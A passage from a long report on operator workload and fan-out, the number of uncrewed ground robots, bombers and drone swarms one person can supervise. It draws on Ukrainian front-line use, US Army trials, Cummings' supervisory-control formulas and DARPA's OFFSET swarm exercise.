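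Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, or two to three people per vehicle on either count. Each vehicle had its own operator, and the brigade used no software to coordinate the vehicles as a group. The brigade rehearsed the assault three times.

Russian fire destroyed none of the vehicles, but mud stopped some, and Boyer says the brigade lost two to it. Pan, a sergeant who helped plan the attack, told UNITED24 Media that one robot got stuck, an armed one bogged down on the way back, and the terrain was a bigger challenge than the Russians. According to The Counteroffensive, the brigade later recovered a stuck robot. Infantry then moved in because the robots could clear the position but not hold it. All these details come from the brigade, which had reason to present the operation as a success, so its admission that mud caused the losses is more credible than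 its account of panic among the Russians.

### Driving without an operator

DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes an armed robot reportedly used in that attack, has automated only small parts of the drive. Its robots drive themselves across short stretches without a link, and then the operator resumes control, according to Euromaidan Press. The company's Oleh Fedoryshyn said Tesla took ten years to make its car autopilot work, even with marked highways. Bidochko finds similar limits elsewhere in Ukraine, where most robots described as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles.

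In October 2026 a robot from Ukraine's Lava regiment drove 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route by itself in combat conditions, and an operator steered it for the remaining 1.4 kilometres, according to *93% of route without operator*, a report on the news site Censor.NET. Some reports, including the one in UA.NEWS, said the robot needed no operator, but the regiment's own figures contradict this. Another robot had first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot followed this model and used its cameras to detect the road and any obstacles.

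If an operator had to steer the scanning robot the whole way, the regiment drove 21.4 kilometres by hand instead of 20. A second trip using the same scan would bring the total to 22.8 kilometres instead of 40. The method therefore reduces manual driving on routes that robots use repeatedly before rain or shelling changes them.

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". At 15 kilometres an hour, about the top speed of such robots, the dispatcher would steer for six minutes of an 80-minute trip and monitor the robot for the rest. The regiment's soldiers say this lets them concentrate on mines and FPV drones lying in wait. Kopach wants one dispatcher to supervise several robots, but the regiment has so far shown one person supervising one robot on a previously scanned route.

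### Off-road driving in the United States

American developers have had more money and no enemy drones overhead, but they have also found open ground difficult. After an assessment of off-road software, Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who then ran the US Army's ground vehicle programmes, said industry was "nowhere near where people think". Even that assessment used trails and unimproved roads, according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. The Army then cancelled its plan to buy robotic combat vehicles and gave three companies $15.5 million to fit self-driving software to a light troop carrier, with prototypes due to reach soldiers in May 2026.

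One of the three, Overland AI, grew out of RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and later won a $2 million contract in a competition in which soldiers designed and ran the missions. The company says in Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* that the competition "exposed brittle technology". Overland AI has an interest in saying this about its rivals, but the remark fits Dean's assessment.

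From August 17 to 28, 2026, soldiers and companies at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested machines for breaching, or opening a lane through mines and other obstacles under fire. In the Army's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, Allums (2026) describes an explosive line charge that clears obstacles while keeping soldiers further away. A self-driving Ford pickup put such a charge into place, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026). Oliverio reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) that the trial also included drone swarms, mine detectors and an anti-drone gun turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire.

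The Army wanted the turret because FPV drones could disrupt a breaching operation. Roaten, in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*, traces the concern to Ukraine, where such drones are widespread. Both armies use ground robots chiefly to keep soldiers away from danger, and neither has yet shown that the robots need fewer operators. The Fort Bragg trial was also easier than conditions at the front. Bidochko notes that Ukrainian robots that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. In July, a month before the trial, the Army hired four companies to build breaching machines that work beyond the operator's line of sight. It plans an assessment in early 2027.

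### The cost of taking back control

A robot that drives itself most of the way still needs a person when it gets stuck. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2003), in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, found that such an intervention lasted 161 seconds on average. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, calculated that if four vehicles needed the same operator's help at once, the last would wait just over eight minutes (3 × 161 = 483 seconds) while the operator dealt with the other three. They cautioned against generalising from one study and thought better interfaces might shorten the time.

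In the early 2000s, the US Army Research Laboratory measured the mental effort of operating a 1.6-tonne robot vehicle called the XUV. Schipani reports in *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* that the XUV drove itself about 94.5% of the time over 646 runs. The operators' workload, rated from 0 to 10, was about three times as high when they had to step in.

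| Terrain | Runs | Interventions | Workload without intervention | Workload during intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, arid | 177 | 48 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Wooded | 181 | 177 | 2.4 | 7.75 |
| Urban | 288 | 106 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

In the woods, the course that planners had judged easier needed 110 interventions and the one they had judged harder needed 67, because bad weather had changed the ground. The workload ratings are rough because two civilian technicians did the driving in the main tests, and because the researchers recorded the maximum when an operator was too busy to give a rating, which inflates the gap.

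The XUV drove itself 93.5% of the time in the woods, almost the same share as the Lava regiment's robot two decades later, but the number of interruptions matters more. The longest XUV runs were 2 kilometres, so the vehicle needed help at least once every 2 kilometres or so, or about ten times on a 20-kilometre supply route. Ten interventions of 161 seconds would take 27 minutes, and each time the operator would have to work out where the robot was and what had gone wrong. The Lava operator steered for a single 1.4-kilometre stretch, which is much easier to plan around.

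Newer research on self-driving cars has a narrower focus. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review, defines takeover time as the time a driver inside the car needs to resume control. A remote operator also has to free the robot and get it moving again, without a direct view of its surroundings. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which operators helped robots through difficult terrain, but warns that intervening can also introduce errors and delays.

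Scholtz (2004) concluded in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* that one person could feasibly control two such vehicles in arid or wooded country, based on the length of interventions and the time operators needed to understand the situation. That estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can safely go unattended. In the kill zone, a robot that stops to wait for its operator may not survive the 161 seconds.

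## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Scholtz estimated that one operator could handle two self-driving off-road vehicles, and Lasar's Group lets one pilot handle up to five bombers. In both cases the limit depends on how long a vehicle can operate without a person's attention and how long the person then needs to deal with it. Researchers use these two times in a formula for fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can effectively control, and have tested it mostly in simulators. The people in these tests set goals for automated vehicles and step in occasionally instead of steering them, which is called supervisory control.

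### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the formula with a timeline. An operator with one vehicle attends to it for $IT$, leaves it alone for $NT$, and then starts again. Each cycle lasts $NT + IT$, and the operator has nothing to do for $NT$ of it. If the operator fills that gap with other vehicles, each taking $IT$, the number of vehicles is the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

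$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a bomber takes 25 minutes to reach its target, the pilot spends 4 minutes on the strike, and the bomber takes 25 minutes to fly home and immediately sets off again. It needs no attention for the 50 minutes between strikes, so one pilot could handle 50/4 + 1 = 13.5 bombers. These numbers are illustrative, though the flight time is close to that of the nearer raids by Lasar's Group.

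One person can supervise far fewer ground robots. A robot that drives at 15 kilometres an hour and needs help every 2 kilometres runs for 8 minutes between interventions. Scholtz and colleagues measured an average of 161 seconds per intervention, so the formula gives 480/161 + 1, or about four robots, twice Scholtz's estimate.

Software can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interactions. *Plan or not* (2014) reports that fan-out in a search-and-rescue task was 1.66 with a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 with one that could. Each robot took up about 60% of the operator's time without planning software and 43% with it, so one operator could not fully supervise three robots in either case.

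Nehme and Cummings point out that the formula holds only under conditions no real operator meets. Vehicles must need help one at a time and get it immediately, and the operator must always choose the right vehicle to help.

### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, relaxed these conditions by adding waiting time ($WT$). A vehicle waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The formula becomes

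$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each bomber in the example waits 6 minutes, one person can supervise 50/(4 + 6) + 1 = 6 bombers, fewer than half as many as before.

The correction is cruder than the original derivation because it counts waiting as interaction, although a waiting bomber does not use up the pilot's time. With six bombers, the pilot would be working for only 24 minutes of each 60-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell count the waiting because the vehicle should have been getting attention during that time. They offer the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a figure measured with four drones may not hold for eight.

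Waits are longest when vehicles arrive together. If all five of a pilot's bombers reach their targets at once, the last one waits 16 minutes while the pilot spends 4 minutes on each of the others, probably within reach of air defences. Launching them 4 minutes apart removes the queue, because each bomber arrives just as the pilot finishes with the one before. A unit can plan these gaps into a raid, but jamming, breakdowns and moving targets can still leave several bombers needing the pilot at once.

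Nehme and Cummings describe an operator handling problems that come up unpredictably as the only server in a queue, like a single clerk at a counter. A standard version of this model, which engineers use for one mechanic looking after several machines, fits the bomber example well. The table assumes that the time between requests varies randomly around 50 minutes, that the length of each interaction varies randomly around 4 minutes, and that the pilot notices every request at once.

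| Bombers | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 1.5 minutes |
| 6 | 43% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 62% | 4 minutes |
| 13 | 83% | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 99% | 27 minutes |

The wait grows slowly at first and then steeply. With six bombers, queues that form by chance account for only 2 of the 6 minutes of waiting assumed above. The other 4 would have to come from the pilot not noticing that a bomber needed help.

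### The 2008 experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulator. Twelve people each supervised four identical armed drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine were serving or trainee officers and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a drone in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes to the mission and one with 13. The drones set out with planned targets and routes, but participants had to reroute them when threats or targets changed, check that they arrived on time, and answer questions from a simulated commander.

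The experiment compared four levels of automation, with three people at each. At the lowest level, participants worked from a text table of arrival times and deadlines. The second level turned the table into a coloured timeline. At the third level, the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended which attack to postpone. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired automatically as soon as they met preset conditions, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

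Once participants had turned to a drone, they took 82 seconds on average to solve its problem. Time spent in a queue behind another drone averaged 35 seconds, and time lost because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Typically a participant had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a danger zone without redirecting it. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, counting the time a drone waited while the operator worked on its problem.

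When Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the formula for the harder session, predicted capacity fell by 36% at the highest level of automation and by as much as 67% at other levels. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons, but the operator still had to replan routes and judge whether each attack was appropriate. Cuts of this size would reduce the 13.5 bombers in the example to between four and nine.

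More help from the software did not steadily improve performance. Participants who received recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, asked for too many postponements and lost track of the drones. Long queues then built up late in the session, when several difficult changes came at once. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group was not effectively controlling even four drones.

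Each level had only three people, which Cummings and Mitchell say limits how far the results generalise. The unnoticed waiting varied widely, with a mean of 264 seconds and a standard deviation of 240, and the overall difference between levels was not statistically significant, so the order of the four levels is uncertain. The large share of unnoticed waiting is a firmer result because it appeared in both sessions and did not differ significantly between levels.

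### The 70% busy-time limit

The original formula also requires the operator to be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. Busy time means time spent perceiving a problem, thinking about it and acting on it.

One of these studies simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to their targets by themselves but can switch to a new target on the way. Forty-two US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would come next. The researchers compared this with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft do worse than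 those handling 10 or 11. They also found that being busy 70% of the time was a valid threshold for predicting a marked decline in performance, and suggested that this threshold could help armed forces decide how many operators they need.

Fan-out is the number of vehicles at which the operator would be busy 100% of the time, so a 70% limit cuts it by 30%. In the example, this lowers the number from 13.5 bombers to 9, before any allowance for unnoticed problems. The table of queues makes the limit plausible, since the average wait is about as long as the strike itself at nine bombers and more than twice as long at 13.

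Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that vehicles waited longer when operators were busier. Including this link in a simulation made it match the experimental data more closely and better predict results for other mixes of vehicles. A model with a fixed waiting time will therefore tend to overestimate how well one person can supervise a large group.

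A low average does not guarantee short waits, however. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person overseeing ten robots that are learning to handle objects such as a brush or a test tube would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is the number of robots multiplied by the share of time each needs help. The paper adds that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and that they come from tests of one robot at a time. It suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help, but a ground robot near the front cannot safely pause.

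### Identical vehicles and fixed neglect times

The formula treats all vehicles as identical and independent. In a mixed group, the operator must choose between different kinds of problems, and switching between them takes time. Nehme and Cummings simulated mixed groups and found that a group's performance depended mainly on how busy the operator was. Replacing some vehicles with a type that needs less attention can help if the operator divides attention sensibly.

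Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the vehicle. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people supervise teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze, after which the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

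The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Losses rose clearly between four and six robots, and the best results came with four to six. Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to attend to as teams grew.

Interaction times hardly changed with team size, but neglect times did. People with few robots had time to spare and kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened the periods when the robots worked alone, whereas people with many robots let them finish. Measuring neglect time with two robots would therefore have greatly overstated how much supervision the robots needed. The fan-out predicted by the original formula rose with the number of robots in the test, and it reached the observed range only with data from teams of six or eight. The version with waiting time gave consistent estimates that were too low. None of the four methods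 that Crandall and Cummings tried reliably predicted the best team size.

Other experiments found different limits. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood, in early work on fan-out, found that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. They expected the number to depend heavily on the task. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which people controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft and from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. A single fan-out figure therefore means little without a description of the operator's job.

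### Checking drones and watching through their cameras

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, used a simulated control room to test how the task affects the number of drones an experienced military operator can supervise. At first, five operators only checked whether the drones were working properly. Comparing each drone's 13 readings against a paper checklist took 5 minutes per drone, and the operators found even five drones exhausting within an hour. After the researchers had the software mark abnormal readings and replaced the forms with a single status icon for each drone on a map, the same operators could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

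Adding graphs of how each reading had changed over time reduced the number of drones the operators could manage to ten at most. Finding the cause of a fault had taken 13 minutes on average, and with the graphs it took less than 5 in 95% of cases. But the operators also spent more time investigating faults.

Using the drones' cameras was much harder. Ten experienced operators each had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones at once. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. When the operators had only one target to follow, they kept it locked 42% of the time with two drones that moved as a pair, compared with 31% with a single drone.

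The researchers then gave single operators software that could move a camera along a chosen path or return it to a list of points, and compared them with teams that had one person per drone. With two drones, one person did about as well as two. With three, one person missed 3% of the vehicles leaving a building and the team missed 1%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of 3.5. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds.

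This experiment is directly relevant to Sine Engineering's self-flying Mavics. Flying may no longer limit how many drones one pilot can supervise, but the need to watch them probably still limits the number to two or three. *FleetScape* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to displays that scatter information across separate video feeds, status panels and flat maps, so that operators must keep working out how these relate. Recognition software that draws attention to the right feed might raise the limit, though an operator who relies on it will also miss whatever the software misses.

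Porat and colleagues also tested a ground robot that patrolled a border fence at 7 kilometres an hour. When one person drove and another watched the fence, they spotted hazards on it in 3 seconds on average and missed 3% of the obstacles. Even with only one robot to handle, a single operator doing both jobs took 9 seconds and missed 6%. The robot would travel about 12 metres in the extra 6 seconds. Only three people took the solo test, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the result fits the experience of Ukrainian crews, who use a navigator alongside the driver.

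### Delivery drones and workload

Much larger numbers come from commercial delivery. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, 2024) tested six trained pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in the company's own flight simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones over the Dallas–Fort Worth area for an hour, then about 60 to 90 for another hour. The researchers estimated the pilots' workload from heart rate, eye movements and other sensor data on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more means overload.

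They compared these estimates with a computer model in which each extra drone adds less workload than the one before:

$$w = a(1 + r \ln n)$$

$a$ is the workload of monitoring one drone, $n$ is the number of drones, and $r$ sets how fast workload grows. The researchers chose $r = 0.5$ based on earlier work. With that value, going from 30 drones to 76, the average in the busier sessions, raises the monitoring workload by about 17%. If every drone added the same amount, it would rise by about 150%. Even with the slower growth, the model gave average workloads of 78 and 92, well into overload. The researchers expected the measured workload to be much lower, because the modelling tool was not designed for one person supervising many drones. The measured workload did stay in or below the normal range throughout. The pilots made 22% fewer clicks and other interactions when more drones were in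 the air.

Adams and colleagues say that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. The results contradict that theory less than this suggests, because Wing's drones receive their orders, fly and deliver without help. The interaction time per drone is therefore close to zero, and the fan-out formula would also predict that one pilot could supervise a huge number of them. The pilots still have to watch for other aircraft and bad weather, but that job grows little with the size of the fleet. They could only pause departures or order drones to land, and the test left out the landing order. A pilot who has to confirm a target for each drone has far more to do.

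The pilots in this study also missed problems. Near the end of each session, the weather report changed and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. In the sessions with about 30 drones, four of the six still had not reacted correctly after more than two minutes. They did better in the busier session, but it always came second, when they knew what to expect. All six were Wing employees, and the company helped run the study.

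There is little other evidence on groups this large. Adams, Uriarte, Sanchez and colleagues (*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, 2022) reviewed about 100 papers for the US Federal Aviation Administration and found no field studies with vehicles flying realistic missions. They also found too little data on more than 10 to 15 vehicles to build a workload model, so they used computer models to compare one person supervising up to 100 independent delivery drones with one person supervising up to 11 drones that work together to light controlled fires along a ridge.

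The fire supervisor had far fewer drones but nearly twice as many different tasks, because the drones and the ground teams had to coordinate. The size of the group had the most influence on workload. In the delivery model, the emergency procedure mattered more. When a second supervisor immediately took over a drone that had lost its link, the first one's workload barely rose. A ratio of one supervisor to 100 drones does not count the second person kept on duty.

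When several drones attack one position, they have to arrive in a set order and somebody has to judge the result, so the work is more like a fire mission than a delivery round. Commercial fleets are therefore a poor guide to how many armed drones one person can supervise. Even in civil use, US rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). The paper also cites a field exercise in which one person supervised 100 robots but repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

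That exercise relied on commanding robots in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. A single command to several robots spreads the interaction time over all of them. With the newer *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator can write one sentence to send up to five drones to look for something, such as a house on fire. If the pilot in the bomber example gave one 4-minute command to a group of five, the interaction time per bomber would fall to 48 seconds and fan-out would rise from 13.5 to 63.5, but each of the five targets would also get only 48 seconds of the pilot's attention.

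## Commanding a group instead of single vehicles

Giving one command to several vehicles raises fan-out. A swarm takes this further: its vehicles coordinate among themselves, so a person can command them as a group. The person sets a goal, and software assigns vehicles to it, prevents collisions and replaces vehicles that drop out. The operator's effort then depends mainly on the number of orders and much less on the number of vehicles.

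### What happens after one order

Some of the most detailed public descriptions of group command come from OFFSET, a DARPA research programme that developed swarms for fighting in towns. Two contractor teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built systems for it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) explains how the Raytheon-led system works.

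To inspect the outside of a building, the operator selects the building and the order. A program called the dispatcher looks for nearby drones with the right cameras, some facing forward to see the walls and one facing down to see the roof. Each drone climbs above the rooftops, plans its own route and tries to find another if something blocks it. When a battery runs low, a fresh drone can take over the task. Planners can also prepare a sequence of orders in advance, and the operator starts each phase with a single signal.

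Northrop Grumman's system builds large orders out of small ones. An "overhead scan" divides an area into regions and sends drones through them, while the software on each drone handles its position, path and obstacles. A "breach" combines watching a building, entering it, exploring it and securing it. The operator draws these orders on a map with simple gestures.

Leaving coordination to software matters most when vehicles depend on each other. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives the example of two robots pushing a box. A person steering both has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight, so the effort grows faster than the number of robots.

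Group command does not abolish the fan-out limit, because some vehicles still need individual attention. Suppose an operator gives $g$ group orders an hour, each taking $G$ minutes, and a share $p$ of the $n$ vehicles also needs individual help, which takes $I$ minutes per vehicle. The operator is then busy for

$$gG + pnI$$

minutes of the hour. The table shows the largest possible swarm for five orders of 4 minutes and 2 minutes per individual problem. The last column applies the 70% limit on busy time.

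| Share of vehicles needing individual help each hour | Operator busy all the time | Operator busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 220 |
| 20% | 100 | 55 |
| 100% | 20 | 11 |

These numbers are illustrative and would be lower if they accounted for queues. In the bottom row, the operator has to confirm a target for every vehicle. Group command still saves that person the work of flying and coordinating the vehicles, but most of the increase in how many vehicles one person can handle is lost.

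### Handling separate drones in turn

One person can also supervise several vehicles without a swarm by dealing with each in turn, as the pilots of Lasar's Group do with their bombers. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) calls such arrangements "single operator, multi-platform" and considers this the best description of current technology, including much of what people call swarming. In its stricter sense, "swarm" means a group of drones that react collectively to new situations. According to the paper, swarms had not yet played a meaningful part on Ukraine's battlefields.

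Supervising separate drones quickly uses up an operator's attention, even when the drones fly themselves. In the *FleetScape* study, six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings automatically. The pilots could select any drone, change its route or fly it by hand. They kept a good grasp of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more, they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to alerts instead.

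RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect automation, and says one person can now control 100. The two figures probably describe different jobs. A limit of five is plausible when each vehicle needs a person's attention, but in the demonstrations with about 100 vehicles, people gave orders to groups.

### The exercise at Fort Campbell

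OFFSET held its sixth and last field exercise from November 3 to 19, 2021, in a mock town at the US Army's Fort Campbell. The robots were small commercial drones and rovers that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives disabled many of the robots that came close.

The Raytheon-led team's swarm commander, the person in charge of the robots, wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of them. The headset showed a miniature model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. Side panels listed the orders under way and the known hazards, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

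Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. During their shifts they wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate. The overload threshold was 60, as in the study of Wing's delivery pilots.

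Over 12 shifts, the average workload estimate was 47. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or 3.1%, reached the overload range (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%). At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. They conclude that one person can command a swarm of 100 varied robots on real missions.

Results from individual shifts suggest that workload depends little on the number of vehicles. On November 11, when rain kept the team indoors, one commander ran a session with 26 simulated vehicles. The average workload was 52, the highest of any shift, and 9% of the estimates were in the overload range. Three days later, the same commander had more than 80 real robots in the town, but the average fell to 43 and 0.5% of the estimates showed overload. The comparison is rough because the team had no speech recordings on November 11 and used a model's average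 instead. Still, the second shift should have been far harder if each robot had added its own share of work.

### When the commanders were overloaded

More than half of the overload came in two shifts. On November 16, visiting officials watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander launched 74 robots, many of them more than once, and some got in each other's way above the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for the robots to resolve this themselves, but stepped in early to keep the display going. About 16% of the estimates in those 35 minutes showed overload, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. The longest period of overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out which robots were active, disabled or in need of new batteries.

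The next day the radio network kept failing in strong wind. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the commander was trying to send orders through a malfunctioning system. Later in the shift, drones of one type began falling out of the sky. Colleagues were asking the commander to recall the others, but the commander could not do so until the position data came back.

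Both commanders said the work became much harder when they had to pick individual robots, which they did because the dispatcher assigned real and simulated robots alike. One commander had to select only the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real ones. Disabling a target with a rover was also slow, because the waypoint had to be within about 60 centimetres of the target. One commander said that when they could not rely on automatic assignment, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for the mission as a whole.

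Delays in the data had a similar effect. At one point the picture in the headset was half a minute or more out of date, but the team kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," the same commander said. Group command reduces the operator's work as long as the software assigns vehicles correctly and the operator knows roughly where they are. When either condition fails, the operator has to manage dozens of vehicles individually.

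### What the overload figure leaves out

A swarm commander's work is largely visual, but the researchers could not measure visual workload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They instead used a fixed value from a model of one person supervising one large drone, which could make the estimates too low at busy moments. Stress probably raised the estimates, because it increases heart rate and breathing, which the software counts as physical effort. The commander on November 16 rated stress at the maximum shortly before the shift began. It is therefore hard to tell whether the true share of overload was above or below 3%.

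The average also includes quiet periods. On November 17, network failures kept almost all the real robots on the ground for the first hour and a half. A commander waiting for engineers to restart a network is not overloaded, but that is little evidence of how hard it is to supervise 100 robots. The 16% from the busy 35 minutes is a better guide to a fast operation, though stress affected that figure more.

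Some of the "100 robots" were simulated. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real robots and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On November 16 the commander used 103 vehicles, but the team had only 91 real robots, so at least 12 were simulated. Northrop Grumman's team demonstrated one user controlling a larger group of 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

DARPA used printed square tags, similar to simple QR codes, to represent enemies, civilians, explosives and pieces of intelligence. A robot's camera read the number on the tag and the software looked up what it represented, so the commander never had to judge from a blurred picture whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues expect that real recognition software would make more mistakes and might raise the workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little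 use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry enough of them.

The exercise had only two commanders, both of them developers, so it does not show what an ordinary soldier could do. The researchers measured workload, not how many targets the swarm found, missed or mistook for something else. The exercise is good evidence that an expert can, most of the time, give orders to a very large group without being overloaded, but much weaker evidence that one soldier could use such a group to attack the right targets.

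### The people around the swarm commander

Northrop Grumman's team organised itself into five roles over several exercises. Each role covered about as much responsibility as one person could take on without being overloaded, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*.

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives, plans the mission and changes the plan as it unfolds, but does not give the swarm orders directly |
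| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into orders for the swarm and reports what it finds |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and the condition of each robot, and fixes faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | Runs launch, recovery, maintenance and safety on the ground |
| Field support staff | Recover robots and prepare them to go out again |

Three people remotely managed the swarm of 174 robots, or 58 robots per person, not counting people on the ground. The operator's job is possible in large part because the engineer deals with individual robots that fail, which lowers the operator's $p$ in the formula above.

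The Raytheon-led team divided the work similarly but used different titles. Its swarm commander did roughly what Northrop Grumman calls the operator's job, and another team member decided which plans and orders to issue. Someone else ran the dispatcher, safety spotters worked in the field, and crews changed batteries. After simulated hits, a person had to wait until most of the disabled drones had landed, then walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. The commanders said that conversations with colleagues added to their workload.

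Group command does nothing to reduce the labour of changing batteries. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on one charge, so keeping 81 of them in the air continuously would take between 243 and 486 battery changes an hour, though in practice many were on the ground at any moment. Northrop Grumman's team blamed logistics, not technology, for never reaching 250 robots in an official field exercise, but thought that support staff would become less necessary as the hardware improved. Group command would save an army people in the control room first, and possibly few elsewhere.

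In the last shift, with 140 real robots in the launch area, two commanders each took half of the team's part of the town. One found the job easier, but the other found it harder because of the extra talk and because it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused something near the boundary. The researchers had workload estimates only for the first, and these stayed in the normal range.

### When a swarm shrinks or grows

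A swarm in combat changes size as vehicles fail, run out of power or get shot down, and as new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Their 34 participants watched a series of seven-second clips of a flock of drones in four colours flying across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

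Sixteen participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by no more than two drones from one clip to the next. When the swarm shrank slightly, they rated their workload the same as or higher than people normally did for a swarm of that size, as if some of the effort from the larger swarm had carried over. When it grew slightly, they rated their workload the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

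The other 18 participants saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that grew or shrank by 4 to 16 at a time. When the number changed by four, the workload pattern was similar but weaker for decreases. When it changed by eight or more, workload no longer carried over, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think that a big change startles people and makes them start afresh. Several participants described feeling panicked or disoriented when many more drones appeared.

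A commander who steadily loses a few drones may thus feel more strain than the shrinking number would suggest, and one who receives a large batch of replacements may briefly miss things. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles gradually where possible. These effects are tentative because the participants were members of the public taking part online, and the paper reports averages and standard errors without testing the differences for statistical significance. As the researchers acknowledge, software can also flag a missing drone automatically, so a commander would spend more time giving tasks and handling new problems than counting drones. At Fort Campbell, workload rose when the commander prepared to send out a large batch of revived drones, but that commander was also writing the orders.

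### Live weapons and military trials in 2026

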